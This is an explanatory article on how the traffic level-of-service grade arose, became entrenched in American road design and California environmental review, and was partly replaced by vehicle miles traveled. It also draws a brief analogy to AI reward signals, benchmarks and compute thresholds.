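# How entrenched metrics get replaced: traffic level of service and the revision of AI objectives

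## What is level of service, and what makes a metric hard to replace?

Level of service (LOS) is a grade from A to F for how freely motor traffic moves on a road or through a junction. An A means drivers can travel at roughly the speed they like, and an F means stop-and-go traffic. American engineers have used the grade since a 1965 manual introduced it. According to the National Academies' *Traffic Capacity Level of Service* (2025), a national review of practice, state transport departments now use it to set policy, plan roads, analyze traffic and explain the results to the public.

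In 2013 California passed a law that took LOS out of the state's environmental reviews, and agencies there now measure how many miles people drive instead. LOS is still widely used elsewhere, including in other parts of California's government. Once people have built laws, fees and software around a number, they find it hard to replace, even if they have come to doubt it. Developers and regulators of AI systems also have to revise numbers that other people depend on.

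### How engineers grade a junction

The grades come from the *Highway Capacity Manual*, a reference book from the Transportation Research Board. The formal definition of LOS is a "quantitative stratification of a performance measure or measures representing quality of service". Engineers measure something on a continuous scale, then divide the scale into six bands. They measure vehicle density on freeways, speed on city streets, and delay at most junctions. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Evolving Use of Level of Service Metrics in Transportation Analysis* explains that the letter should represent how good the trip seems to the traveler and let people without technical training understand the result of a technical analysis.

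Level of service at a junction with signals is based on control delay, the extra time the signals add to each driver's trip. *Control Delay*, from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), gives the manual's definition, which includes time spent slowing down, standing still, moving up in the queue and getting back to speed. Engineers average the delay over all the vehicles in a set period. The City of SeaTac, near Seattle, gives the weekday evening peak hour as an example, while the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) refers to the busiest 15 minutes.

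The delay bands below come from TxDOT's *Results and Measure of Effectiveness (MOEs)*, which follows the manual's seventh edition, published in 2022 and still current. The McTrans Center's *Highway Capacity Manual* page lists some newer draft chapters, but they cover only freeways. The traffic descriptions are shortened from the U.S. Department of Transportation's.

| Grade | Traffic in general | Delay at signals (seconds per vehicle) | Delay at stop signs (seconds per vehicle) |
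|---|---|---|---|
| A | Free flow | up to 10 | up to 10 |
| B | Reasonably free flow | over 10, up to 20 | over 10, up to 15 |
| C | Stable, but most drivers cannot choose their speed | over 20, up to 35 | over 15, up to 25 |
| D | Close to unstable | over 35, up to 55 | over 25, up to 35 |
| E | Unstable, with short stoppages | over 55, up to 80 | over 35, up to 50 |
| F | Breakdown, stop-and-go | over 80 | over 50 |

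The edges of the bands are conventions. Traffic doesn't physically change when average delay at a signal passes 55 seconds, the current line between D and E. An average delay of 30 seconds earns a C at a signal and a D at a stop sign. In the 1994 edition, delay included only the time a vehicle stood still, and a table of its grades, *LOS Designation in the Highway Capacity Manual (1994)*, puts the line between D and E at 40 seconds.

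Suppose 2,000 vehicles pass through a junction in the evening peak hour. On the northern approach, 800 vehicles lose 45 seconds each; on the southern, 600 vehicles lose 50 seconds each; on the eastern, 400 vehicles lose 70 seconds each; and on the western, 200 vehicles lose 75 seconds each. The total delay is 36,000 + 30,000 + 28,000 + 15,000 = 109,000 seconds. The average is therefore 109,000 / 2,000 = 54.5 seconds per vehicle, which gives the junction a D.

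If the eastern queue moves a little more slowly, so that its drivers lose 75 seconds instead of 70, the total delay rises by 2,000 seconds and the average by one second, to 55.5. The junction now gets an E, even though no single approach has changed grade, since the eastern approach already had an E. Yet the average could have risen from 36 seconds to 54.5 without changing the junction's grade. The letter is even less informative at the bottom of the scale, where average delays of 81 seconds and five minutes both get an F.

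Averaging can also hide failing lanes. A group of lanes gets an F if more vehicles arrive than it can pass, regardless of delay. But the grade for the whole junction depends only on average delay, so a junction with a D can contain lanes with an F.

Engineers can't measure the delay a building will cause before it exists, so they have to forecast it from estimates of future traffic. Oregon's transport department told the National Academies that LOS is easy to manipulate, because minor adjustments to the inputs can decide whether a project meets its target. That is one department's opinion, but the arithmetic above makes it easy to believe for any junction near the boundary between two grades.

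### What a letter can set off

In California, the grade mattered most to builders during environmental review. Under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), a public agency, usually a city or county, must study the likely environmental effects of a project, such as an apartment block or a wider road, before approving it. The agency can judge each effect against a threshold of significance, a level above which it will normally treat the effect as significant. If there is substantial evidence that an effect may be significant, the California Natural Resources Agency's *Guidelines for the Implementation of the California Environmental Quality Act* (2018) require a full environmental impact report. The developer can sometimes avoid the report by changing the project early to reduce the harm. Such a change, or a payment for the same purpose, is called mitigation. As Los Angeles City Planning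 points out, exceeding a threshold does not determine whether a project goes ahead. An agency may approve a project even if its significant effects cannot feasibly be avoided.

Before July 2020, many agencies used an LOS grade as the threshold for significant traffic impacts. In San Diego County, a project that produced a grade of E or worse had a significant impact, according to the County of San Diego's *What is Senate Bill 743?*. The usual mitigation was a wider road, a new signal or a turn lane. If the invented junction had been in the county, a project that added the extra second would have crossed the threshold.

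California's replacement measure is vehicle miles traveled (VMT), the total distance driven by motor vehicles. The *Technical Advisory on Evaluating Transportation Impacts in CEQA* (2018), from the Governor's Office of Planning and Research, recommends that agencies count travel by cars and light trucks and include the full length of each trip, even where it crosses the city boundary. For homes and offices, it recommends measuring miles per resident or per employee. For shops, it recommends measuring the change in total miles, because a new shop mostly draws customers from other shops and may shorten their trips.

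LOS describes traffic at one place at a busy time, so it reflects a driver's effect only while they pass through, whereas VMT includes every mile of the trip. A car waiting three minutes at a red light adds to delay without adding to VMT. Driving forty miles on an empty highway at night adds forty miles to VMT and hardly any delay.

So the same building can look good on one measure and bad on the other. Suppose an apartment block stands beside the invented junction and its residents drive eight miles a day each. Their cars join a crowded queue and may lower the junction's grade from D to E. If the block stood on open land beyond the suburbs, its residents might drive thirty miles a day each, through junctions that all keep their A. An LOS threshold flags the first location and a VMT threshold the second. VMT can also mislead, because miles per resident is a measure of efficiency, and a very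 large project can score well on it while adding a great many miles in total.

### Why a metric stays in use

Both measures are proxies, measurable quantities that people use in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Control delay is a proxy for the quality of a driver's trip, and the City of SeaTac also describes it as a surrogate for discomfort and fuel consumption. When California's agencies put LOS into environmental review, they used it as a proxy for something further removed from delay, the harm that a project's traffic does to the environment. A proxy can serve one of these goals well and another badly, so whether LOS is a good metric depends on the goal.

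Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people or systems optimize for it. The proxy may follow the goal closely as long as nobody acts on it. Once people are rewarded for improving the proxy, they look for the easiest way to improve it, which may not help the goal. For example, a city that wants a better grade at a junction could give cars longer green lights and make pedestrians wait. Because the grade for cars leaves out pedestrians, it would improve even if the street became worse for the people on it.

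A metric's dependents are the rules, contracts, fees, tools and habits that take it as an input, and LOS has many. All 41 state transport departments that answered the National Academies' survey use the grade: about 40 in traffic engineering studies, 39 in designing roads and junctions, 34 in explaining impacts to the public, and 26 in environmental impact studies. Many have fixed targets, commonly D in cities and C in the countryside. Washington State requires local governments to include LOS standards for important highways in their plans. Engineers' standard software reports the letter grade. These counts show how widely the grade is used but are weaker evidence of how much it decides, since the survey also included cases where departments weigh it together with other measures.

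Habit also makes a metric hard to replace. The U.S. Department of Transportation found that some state and local planners believed federal rules required them to reach a certain grade. The Federal Highway Administration had to issue a memo in 2016 saying that it had no such rule for the national highway network. The confusion is understandable, because federal regulations do refer engineers to a design guide that recommends LOS targets. California's legislature had never required LOS in environmental review either, according to a guide from the engineers' professional body, ITE (2021), but LOS had become the most common measure of traffic impacts there.

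A metric is locked in when, whatever its merits, it stays in use because so much depends on it that it is hard to change. Whoever changes it has to rewrite the rules, recalibrate the software, retrain the staff and decide what to do about projects already under way. Wide use alone does not prove lock-in. An engineer who times a signal has good reason to want to know the delay, and would probably measure it even without a manual. Better evidence is that people keep using a measure for a purpose they think it serves badly, or because they wrongly believe they must.

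Goodhart's law and lock-in are different problems, but they can have the same cause. When an agency attaches consequences to a metric, it gives people a reason to manipulate the number, which can make the metric less accurate. The metric can also become harder to remove, because replacing it means undoing the rules that now depend on it.

### What "replacement" can mean

People say California "replaced" LOS with VMT. "Replaced" can refer to three separate events, and much of the disagreement over whether a metric is really gone comes from confusing them.

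A new metric can be added without replacing the old one. In 2010 the *Highway Capacity Manual* added separate grades for walking, cycling and public transport to the one for cars, with no formula for combining them into a single letter. Depending on the type of road or path, between 14 and 20 of the departments in the National Academies' survey use no particular method for these other kinds of travel. VMT was also an addition at first. OPR's *SB 743 Frequently Asked Questions* notes that agencies used it in environmental reviews to estimate greenhouse gases, air pollution and energy use before the 2013 law made it the measure of transport impacts.

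A metric can lose its legal force while people go on calculating it. In California, delay to drivers generally no longer counts as a significant environmental effect, but cities may still keep LOS standards in their own plans and zoning codes. If a project breaks such a standard, OPR holds that the conflict does not belong in the environmental review. The city may still ask the developer for a turn lane under its ordinary planning powers.

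The old metric can also stop affecting decisions, so that no plan, fee or approval changes because of it. This is harder to observe than a change in the law, since an office can go on printing a grade that nobody acts on, or drop the grade for one purpose and keep it for another. California's transport department announced in its *VMT-Focused Transportation Impact Study Guide* (2020) that it would move away from requesting LOS analyses of land use projects, but its highway design manual from the same year, as the National Academies describe it, had a target of C to E for urban freeways. Oregon, by contrast, is counted among the states that use LOS, but the grade is optional on its state highways, where the department judges traffic by the ratio of vehicles to road capacity.

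### The numbers in AI that invite the comparison

The transport agencies above do not compare roads to AI. The comparison is an inference, based on the fact that AI also has proxy metrics that other things depend on.

A reward signal is the score that training pushes an AI system to increase. For a chatbot, the goal might be honest and useful answers, but the score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human or AI judgments of which answers are better.

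A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Like an LOS grade, it turns a complicated performance into a score that a buyer or journalist can read at a glance.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Legislators can count computation more easily than they can measure how dangerous a model is. Near the threshold, a small difference in computation can decide whether the duties apply.

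## How did level of service become the standard for roads and new buildings?

American research on how many vehicles a road could carry began to appear around 1920, but congestion was rare and local traffic authorities relied on rules of thumb. According to Kittelson's *Historical Overview of the Committee on Highway Capacity and Quality of Service*, the need for a common method grew once the federal government started planning a national road network. In 1941 President Franklin D. Roosevelt appointed a committee to outline the network. O. K. Normann, a young engineer at the federal Bureau of Public Roads, did much of the committee's background analysis.

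The multilane highways that Normann wanted to study were never full, so he couldn't count the cars on a crowded one. Instead, he placed a recording instrument at each end of a short stretch of road and calculated each vehicle's speed from the times it passed them. The closer together two vehicles were, the more similar their speeds. Normann assumed that vehicles on a full road would be separated by the gap at which the difference in speed disappeared. That gap was about two seconds at roughly 35 miles per hour, or 1,800 vehicles per lane per hour.

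In 1944 the Highway Research Board, now the Transportation Research Board, set up a committee on highway capacity with Normann as chairman. The first *Highway Capacity Manual* followed in 1950 and became the standard American method.

The manual defined three kinds of capacity. Basic capacity was the most cars that could pass a point in an hour under nearly ideal conditions, and possible capacity was the most that could pass under the conditions on the actual road. Practical capacity was the most that could pass without "unreasonable delay, hazard, or restriction to the drivers' freedom to maneuver". Designing a road for its possible capacity meant planning for a full road, so the practical figure was important. But it depended on what counts as unreasonable, and people can disagree about that. Normann's early paper *Highway Capacity* had tied practical capacity to the restrictions that drivers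 could "reasonably be expected to tolerate".

### How the committee arrived at six grades

By the early 1960s many committee members wanted a single definition of capacity and a separate term for traffic conditions. In early 1963 they voted to put "level of service" into the next edition, although they still disagreed about how it would work. The Bureau of Public Roads lent them five employees to draft the manual, and it was these employees who defined the grades. Kittelson traces each one to its origin:

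| Grade | What the drafters wanted it to represent |
|---|---|
| A | A standard above practical capacity, which the chief engineer of the New Jersey Turnpike wanted for toll roads |
| B | Practical capacity in the countryside |
| C | Practical capacity, as in the 1950 manual |
| D | The highest volumes that roads sustained in everyday use, especially California freeways |
| E | Possible capacity, as in the 1950 manual |
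| F | Any kind of breakdown, added as an afterthought |

The committee accepted the scheme after a heated debate. At one point Howard Hanna, one of the drafters, joked that its members seemed to believe God had created the heavens, the earth and five levels of service. The new edition was dated 1965 but came out in 1966.

Ideally, the grade would have reflected safety, comfort, convenience and cost as well as speed. Keese, Pinnell and Drew (1965), in *Highway Capacity*, report that the committee settled on speed and the ratio of traffic volume to capacity because it had too little data to value or weigh the other factors. They also note that the manual does not explain how the committee chose the numerical limits of the grades. They did not mean this as a criticism, since they thought a handbook did not need to justify every value.

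Keese and colleagues did try to supply a justification, by treating traffic as a compressible fluid. If speed falls linearly as a road gets more crowded, density is *J*(1 − *u*/*F*), where *u* is the speed, *F* the speed on an empty road and *J* the density of a complete jam. Flow, the number of vehicles passing per hour, is density times speed, so it is highest when *u* is half of *F*. They also defined a "kinetic energy" of traffic, proportional to density times speed squared, which is highest when *u* is two-thirds of *F*. They put the boundary between D and E at that speed, where flow is 8/9 of its maximum, and described D as acceptable for urban design.

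This justifies the boundary only if one already accepts that traffic should maximize this kind of energy. The justification also came after the drafters had set their grades, which they based on the older capacities and what they knew of freeways.

### Why the grades spread

The grades separated a technical question from a policy question. A road has one capacity but can provide many levels of service, depending on how many people use it. An engineer who reported a practical capacity under the 1950 manual had already judged how much crowding was acceptable. With the 1965 manual, the engineer could report the volume a road would carry at each grade and let administrators choose the grade. Officials planning a national network could ask for the same grade in two states, even if differences in terrain and truck traffic meant the roads would carry different volumes.

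Letters also helped engineers communicate with people outside the profession. According to the FHWA, decision-makers readily recognize an F as a sign of poor traffic operations. The letters' similarity to school grades probably helped, though these sources include no test of that explanation.

The likeness to school grades could also mislead. The drafters meant C to match the practical capacity that engineers had been using since 1950, and A was a standard for people who paid a toll. But a C is mediocre at school, so a voter who sees one on a traffic report might reasonably think the road needs fixing.

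The letter grades stayed the same while the measurements behind them changed. Kittelson writes that people often criticized the measures in the 1965 manual as inappropriate or unreliable guides to driver satisfaction, even as the grades became widely accepted. When later editions changed how engineers measured delay at signals, an agency whose rules specified a D could keep that standard, although a D no longer meant quite the same thing.

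### Design guides and state targets

Engineers first adopted level of service grades for designing roads. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) publishes the national design guide, *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets*, which engineers call the Green Book. The guide includes a table of recommended grades for different types of road.

This guide is the source of the mistaken belief that federal rules require a certain grade. It is one of the federal design standards for the National Highway System. The Federal Highway Administration's *Revision of Thirteen Controlling Criteria for Design and Documentation of Design Exceptions* (2016) explains that these standards apply whoever pays for the project. But the guide's table of grades is only guidance, as Mooney told the agency's field offices in *Level of Service on the National Highway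 System* (2016). States do not have to use the *Highway Capacity Manual* to analyze a project if another method suits it better.

To remove the grades from the Green Book, AASHTO's member states would have to agree on a new edition, and the federal government would have to adopt it. The states would then have to revise their own manuals, many of which have similar targets. New Hampshire and Ohio, for example, each have a table of targets for four types of road in four types of terrain or location. Of the 16 entries, 13 are identical, which suggests a common source.

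States vary in the grades they target. The usual pair is D in cities and C in the countryside, but in a National Academies table of 16 states, only Arkansas, Florida, New Mexico, New York, Washington and Wyoming have exactly that pair. Texas treats it as the minimum, Missouri accepts an E in cities at peak times, and Alaska refers its designers to AASHTO's recommendations. Montana, which did not answer the National Academies' survey, also sets minimum grades by type of road in *Level of Service Criteria*, part of its Department of Transportation's road design manual.

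Under these targets, Illinois may build an interchange, with ramps and a bridge, at a junction that would still be graded E or F in its design year after conventional improvements.

A state can usually change its own level of service (LOS) targets without new legislation, but it has to find every document that relies on them. Weiss, Buckmaster and Carbee (2025), in *Re-Examining Level of Service as a Measure of Effectiveness for Roadway Improvements*, studied this for Ohio's transport department, which hoped to build and maintain less pavement. They warned that any change in targets or methods would have a "ripple effect", and their suggestions covered three state manuals. They recommended reporting total miles driven and hours traveled for some projects, but also that Ohio's manual on access to highways refer to the LOS targets in its traffic analysis manual, which would tie the two manuals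 more closely together.

### City plans, environmental review and developer fees

Cities extended the grade from road design to decisions about buildings. California requires every city and county to have a general plan, a long-term policy for land use and development, with a section on roads. Many councils adopted a letter grade in that section, often a D, though the state did not require one. To remove the grade, a council has to hold public hearings and amend the plan, and the amendment may need an environmental review.

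CEQA, enacted in 1970, created a need for thresholds of significance. An agency deciding whether extra traffic was significant could use the grade in the city's plan, which its consultants already knew how to forecast. This practice was a custom, and an agency could legally have chosen another measure, but it would have needed evidence to support the new threshold and a new way of forecasting. A familiar method was attractive because opponents of a project can challenge its review in court.

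Agencies also used the grade to decide what developers should pay for. Maryland's rules require mitigation at junctions that a project pushes below D. In Arizona, if a road would fall below C even without a new development, the developer must keep the project from making the grade worse.

A city can also charge a standard fee. If it forecasts that 3,000 new homes will push twenty junctions below D, and that fixing them will cost $12 million, it could charge $4,000 per home. Since the late 1980s, California's Mitigation Fee Act has required cities to show a reasonable relationship between such a fee and the development that pays it. The act does not require LOS, but a city that has used LOS to justify its fee can't drop it without a new study and a new list of projects. It also has to decide what to do with money it has already collected for turn lanes.

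### The laws of 1990

In California and Washington, the grade became part of state law in 1990. California's voters approved a higher gasoline tax that June, along with a requirement for urban counties to run congestion management programs. Each program had to set LOS standards for a network of major roads, no lower than E except where a road was already at F. If a road fell below its standard, the city responsible had to prepare a plan to deal with it or risk losing some of its gasoline tax money.

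The California law also gave counties three ways to calculate the grade: the latest *Highway Capacity Manual*, a consistent local method, or Circular 212. The manual's committee had published the circular in 1980 as interim material until the next edition. That edition came out in 1985, but Kittelson found that some agencies were still using the circular around 2000.

The congestion programs then influenced environmental review. The state's sample CEQA checklist came to include a question about whether a project would exceed an LOS standard set by the county's congestion management agency. The legal standard for managing roads thus reinforced the custom of using LOS to judge environmental harm. In 1996 the legislature let counties leave the congestion programs if enough of their local governments agreed, but leaving did not change any city's general plan or fees.

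Washington's Growth Management Act, also from 1990, tied LOS directly to building permits. Local governments must set standards for their own main roads and refuse any development that would push a road below its standard, unless improvements will be in place within six years. Planners call this rule concurrency. The act lets local governments choose the measure and the standard, so the use of letter grades is partly custom even in Washington. But they must have some standard to apply the permit rule, and only the legislature can change that requirement.

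Federal law did much less to make level of service (LOS) the standard. The U.S. Department of Transportation found only a few direct mentions of LOS in federal laws and regulations. One was in the rules on which projects qualified for certain federal funds. Congress deleted the references in 2015 but kept the same kinds of projects eligible. This was easy because the funding did not depend on the LOS grade.

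### Software and training

For the 1985 edition, the committee required that every method be workable with pencil and paper, because many engineers did not yet have computers. It dropped this rule for the 1994 update and began to include procedures practical only with specialized software. By 2000 the manual had more than 1,100 pages, and outside companies sold programs that carried out its methods.

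States then built the software into their own procedures. Illinois requires engineers to use the Highway Capacity Software to analyze junctions, and approves results from other programs only if they are comparable. North Carolina had its own program, with default values from local data, to calculate how much traffic a road could carry at each grade. The North Carolina Department of Transportation's *NCLOS Program Update for the HCM 6th Edition* describes how the state later had the program updated for a new edition of the Highway Capacity Manual. Moving to a different metric would probably cost more than such an update, because the local data might not include what the new metric needs.

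Training accompanied the manual from the beginning. Normann taught regularly at Yale's Bureau of Highway Traffic and gave seminars around the world. *The Highway Capacity Manual* (2014), a history of the manual's research, calls it a standard for almost every kind of highway facility in the United States. But some departments that the National Academies interviewed wanted help from other states in applying the manual's newer methods. If engineers need help to keep up with a manual they already know, a new metric would take them more effort to learn.

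Research has also tended to strengthen the manual. Weiss and colleagues found little national research on alternatives to LOS, because most new work goes into the *Highway Capacity Manual* as extra chapters. The pedestrian grade was added this way. Such additions may improve the manual, but they leave agencies that want to stop using grades with fewer alternatives.

### How firmly is the grade locked in?

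The best national evidence is the National Academies' 2025 survey, published as NCHRP Synthesis 652. All 41 departments that responded use LOS, but only 10 reported a state policy or law that affects how they use or define it. Of the rest, 22 reported none, 7 were unsure, and 2 did not answer. State requirements therefore do not seem to be why most departments use LOS.

They also use it despite a well-known defect. F has no subdivisions, so 20 departments use extra measures of how bad the congestion is, such as how far it extends or how long it lasts. Minnesota has divided F on freeways into five levels, from 43 vehicles per mile of lane to more than 150. These efforts to repair the scale could be a sign of lock-in, but they could also mean that the departments find the rest of it useful.

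The continued use of old editions is stronger evidence of inertia. Illinois still uses the 1994 manual for some calculations on two-lane highways, and Vermont's design policy refers to the 2000 edition. But for most types of road, about three-quarters of the departments that answered use the latest edition to analyze car traffic, so most of them can evidently update the method without giving up the letter grades.

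Some departments have reduced the grade's role. Kentucky advises engineers not to make it the main measure when reporting detailed traffic simulations. Virginia left LOS off its list of measures for traffic operations, though engineers may still report it. The survey still counts both states as users, along with Oregon, which complained that LOS is easy to manipulate.

The survey covered state departments, and most respondents were engineers in planning, traffic and design offices. It did not cover the cities and counties that approve most buildings, where the grade is tied to plans and fees. It also did not measure how hard it would be for a department to stop using the grade.

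### Does path dependence explain it?

A process is path dependent if early events affect where it ends up, even after the original reasons for them have gone. The economic historian Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) gives the best-known example. He argued that the QWERTY keyboard became standard because typists learned it and employers bought the machines that typists knew, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. He identified three causes of lock-in: the parts of a system must fit together, each user benefits when others use the same system, and skills are expensive to replace.

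The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out the mathematics in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Suppose people choose between methods X and Y, one after another, in random order. Half prefer X and half prefer Y, each by 10 points. Each person also gains one point for every earlier user of the method they choose. At first everyone picks their favorite. But if X gets more than 10 users ahead, even people who prefer Y do better with X, so everyone chooses X from then on. In general, people abandon their favorite when the other method's lead is greater than *g*/*r*, where *g* is the strength of their preference and *r* is the benefit from each earlier user. One method eventually gets that far ahead, and which one it is depends on the random order in which people choose.

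Neither economist wrote about traffic grades, so applying their theories to LOS is an inference. David's three causes fit well. A city's fees, environmental thresholds and software have to work together. A consultant who knows the manual can work in almost any state. Retraining the people who calculate LOS costs much more than deleting a letter grade from a rulebook.

Arthur's model fits the persistence of LOS better than its origin. In Kittelson's account, a national committee, with staff from the federal agency that led the research, chose the system, and other agencies adopted it. It did not compete with rival grading systems and win by luck. Chance had more influence on the details. Grade A came from a toll-road engineer's request, and grade F was an afterthought that Minnesota later had to divide into five.

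Economists also disagree about whether lock-in does any harm. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for a better keyboard than QWERTY was weak. If no alternative is good enough to justify switching, people may be right to keep what they have. That may be true of level of service for timing signals but not for environmental review.

The models also leave out legislation. Users in Arthur's model choose one at a time, and none of them can make the others switch. A city in Washington may not even be allowed to drop its standard. But a legislature can change the rule for every city at once, so no city has to switch before the others.

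## What did level of service reward, and was it a bad measure?

Once a poor grade can trigger a full environmental report, developers and cities have a reason to avoid one. A developer can build where the roads are empty, build less, or pay to make more room for cars. A city can drop plans that would take room away from cars. None of these is sure to help the environment, and some can make people drive more.

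### Counting vehicles instead of people

Engineers average control delay over vehicles, so a bus with forty passengers counts the same as a car with one. Suppose 1,000 cars carrying 1,200 people and 20 buses carrying 800 people pass through a junction in the peak hour. Each car is delayed 50 seconds and each bus 60. After the city turns one lane into a bus lane, each car is delayed 57 seconds and each bus 20.

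| Average delay (invented numbers) | Before the bus lane | After the bus lane |
|---|---|---|
| Per vehicle | 50.2 seconds (D) | 56.3 seconds (E) |
| Per person | 54.0 seconds | 42.2 seconds |

The average traveler gets through almost 12 seconds sooner, but the junction's grade drops from D to E. In a city that treats an E as a significant impact, the bus lane therefore counts as harming the environment. Cycle lanes can have the same problem, as happened with San Francisco's bicycle plan.

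### A hundred homes in two places

Weighting each vehicle by the number of people in it would fix the bus lane problem but would do little about where developers build. Suppose a developer can put 100 homes on a vacant lot in the middle of the city (an infill site) or on open land at its edge. The city's level of service standard is a D. The numbers are invented.

| | Infill site | Edge of the city |
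|---|---|---|
| Miles driven per household per day | 25 | 60 |
| Total miles per day | 100 × 25 = 2,500 | 100 × 60 = 6,000 |
| Nearby junctions studied | 1 | 5 |
| Average delay before | 54 seconds (D) | 12 seconds each (B) |
| Average delay after | 56 seconds (E) | 14 seconds each (B) |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

The homes at the edge pass the level of service test, even though they add 3,500 more miles of driving a day than the infill homes, or about 1.3 million more a year.

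The edge homes may even cause more delay than the infill homes. If 2,000 drivers already use the busy junction in the peak hour, the infill homes delay each of them by two seconds, or 4,000 seconds in total. If 1,000 drivers already use each of the five quiet junctions, the edge homes add 10,000 seconds, also at two seconds per driver. The infill project fails because its delay falls at a junction that was one second away from level of service E.

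The developer could also shrink the infill project to 50 homes. If delay rises in proportion to the number of homes, the average delay would then be 55 seconds, which is still a D. But if the other 50 households live at the edge instead, the 100 households together would drive 1,250 + 3,000 = 4,250 miles a day, 70% more than if they had all lived on the infill site.

Volker, Lee and Fitch (2020), in *Assessing Transportation Impacts Using Vehicle Miles Traveled Rather Than Level of Service*, describe the same incentive in California. Roads at the urban fringe have little traffic, so a project there seems to have little impact, although it often adds more driving and congestion than a similar project in the city. A study of nearby junctions can miss much of this because the new residents have spread out over many routes by the time they reach the crowded parts of the city.

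### Who pays for the turn lane

Suppose the average delay at the busy junction was once 36 seconds, and nine earlier projects of 100 homes each added two seconds, bringing it to 54, one second short of an E. The junction stayed at D throughout, so none of their developers had to pay. The tenth developer adds the same two seconds but has to build a turn lane for $1 million, or $10,000 per home. Shared among all ten projects, the lane would have cost $1,000 per home. Charging every developer a standard fee, instead of requiring mitigation from a single project, avoids some of this unfairness.

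Charging more where roads are crowded makes some sense, because a car that joins a busy road delays others more than one that joins an empty road, as the planning professor Michael Manville points out in *Induced Travel Estimation Revisited* (2024). But LOS review charges only newcomers, even though everyone who drives through the junction at rush hour causes delay, including people who have lived nearby for thirty years.

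Their money mostly buys road space. The State Smart Transportation Initiative's *Modernizing Mitigation* (2018), a guide for local officials, argues that the conventional focus on paying for more road capacity has created many problems, including that the new capacity tends to fill up.

### Why wider roads fill up

In 1928 a Los Angeles transport official complained that newly widened streets were immediately "glutted" with cars that had previously spent more time in garages. The economist Anthony Downs described the process in 1962. When a road gets faster at rush hour, drivers switch to it from other routes, other times of day and other ways of traveling, until the road is slow again. Manville notes that this can happen even if nobody drives an extra mile.

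Induced travel is the extra driving that would not have happened without the new capacity. Some people make trips they would have skipped, or drive to a better store further away. Over ten or twenty years, developers may also build homes further out because the commute has become bearable. Researchers can't pick out an induced trip by watching traffic, so they usually compare the amount of road and the amount of driving across whole regions. They express the result as an elasticity:

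elasticity = percentage change in miles driven ÷ percentage change in lane miles

A lane mile is one mile of a single lane. If the elasticity is 1, adding 10% to the lane miles adds 10% to the driving, so each lane is as full as before. If it is 0.4, driving rises by about 4% and traffic per lane falls by 5% to 6%. People gain extra travel in both cases, but they get much relief from congestion only when the elasticity is lower.

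The best-known estimate comes from Duranton and Turner's *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), which used data on interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. The two economists could not simply compare roads with traffic, because governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow, or where they want to revive a declining economy. The economists needed differences in road supply that were unrelated to modern demand for driving.

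Duranton and Turner used old maps to predict how much interstate each city had, then related driving to the prediction. Cities have more interstate today if they lay on explorers' routes from 1835 to 1850, the railroads of 1898, or the government's 1947 highway plan. After allowing for population and geography, it is hard to see how an explorer's route could affect driving in 2003 except through the roads that followed it. Their preferred estimate of the elasticity of driving with respect to interstate was 1.03, with a standard error of 0.11, for a likely range of roughly 0.8 to 1.25.

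Other methods gave similar answers. An ordinary comparison between areas gave 0.86, and a comparison of changes over time gave 1.00. The explorers' routes alone gave 0.75, but with a larger margin of error. Estimates for other major city roads were mostly lower, between 0.66 and 0.90 with controls for population and other factors. The old maps predict those roads poorly, so they could not be used to check these estimates.

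Even if the elasticity is 1, new lanes account for only a small part of the growth in interstate driving in Duranton and Turner's data. The average area had about 12% more interstate lanes in 2003 than in 1983, while driving on interstates more than doubled.

### The dispute over the size of the effect

Other researchers have found smaller effects. In Access Magazine's *Induced Travel Studies Inducing Bad Investments*, the planning scholar Robert Cervero reported that across 34 California counties, 10% more lane miles went with 6% more driving in the near term. He also found that growth in traffic led to more road building. In another study of 24 widened stretches of California freeway, he attributed only about half the added traffic to the widening, for an elasticity of about 0.4.

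The argument now has financial consequences because California requires agencies to offset the driving that new highways induce. Planners there use a calculator that, according to Caltrans (2025), assumes an elasticity of 1.0 for interstates and 0.75 for other major highways. In Manville's example, 20 new lane miles around Riverside and San Bernardino produce an estimate of about 100 million extra miles of driving a year. In 2023 Southern California's regional planning association, which wants to build a network of toll lanes, asked a panel of experts whether an elasticity of 1 was right. The practitioners were more skeptical of that figure than the academics were.

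Manville, who ran the panel, favored a value of 1 for ordinary freeway lanes. Later studies of Japan, Europe and the United States, using different methods, also gave results close to 1. He thinks Cervero's freeway study missed driving induced on other roads and treated neighboring segments of the same widening project as independent. He also argues that the obvious alternative, the travel models planners use for forecasts, tends to underestimate induced travel. That underestimate would also make a widening project look better than it is in an LOS study, because the forecast would leave out some of the cars that later fill the new lane.

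Manville's case is convincing for urban freeways, but the estimate doesn't apply to every road. *Investigating the Ability to Assess VMT Impacts of Rural Capacity-Enhancing Projects* (Dion, Patire and colleagues, 2026) did not find consistently strong or stable effects in California's rural counties, though data quality was a problem. For local roads, the State Smart Transportation Initiative's *We don’t need to overthink induced demand to act on it* (2025) cites a New Jersey study in which 10% more lane miles led to only 1% to 3% more driving.

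The argument that LOS mitigation made people drive more is strong for freeway interchanges but weaker for small repairs, such as turn lanes and signals on local streets, which make up much of the mitigation. A turn lane can still do harm in other ways, such as widening the street that pedestrians have to cross.

Duranton and Turner estimate that 5% to 21% of the extra driving comes from people moving into the area. Some of them would have driven just as much in the city they left, which matters for the climate but not for a planner counting a region's traffic. UC ITS's *Re-Examining Induced Travel in California* describes a Berkeley project to test whether population and economic activity explain more of the extra travel than changes in residents' habits.

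### What a switch would have changed in Davis and Los Angeles

In *Leaving Level-of-Service Behind*, Lee and Handy (2018) examined what LOS had required of projects in Davis, a city near Sacramento. They compared the traffic impacts in the projects' environmental reports with their own forecasts of vehicle miles traveled (VMT) from several models. They found that LOS had led the city to build expensive road capacity, and that switching to VMT could mean lighter review for projects whose location or design reduced driving.

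One example is Nishi Gateway, a plan for 650 households, shops and research space on 50 acres. Lee, in *Leaving Level of Service Behind*, a set of slides on the research, shows what each kind of review would have asked of it:

| | Review by LOS | Review by VMT |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | More delay at local junctions and a freeway interchange; congestion during construction | Near transit; in an area where residents drive little; fails the equivalent test for workplaces |
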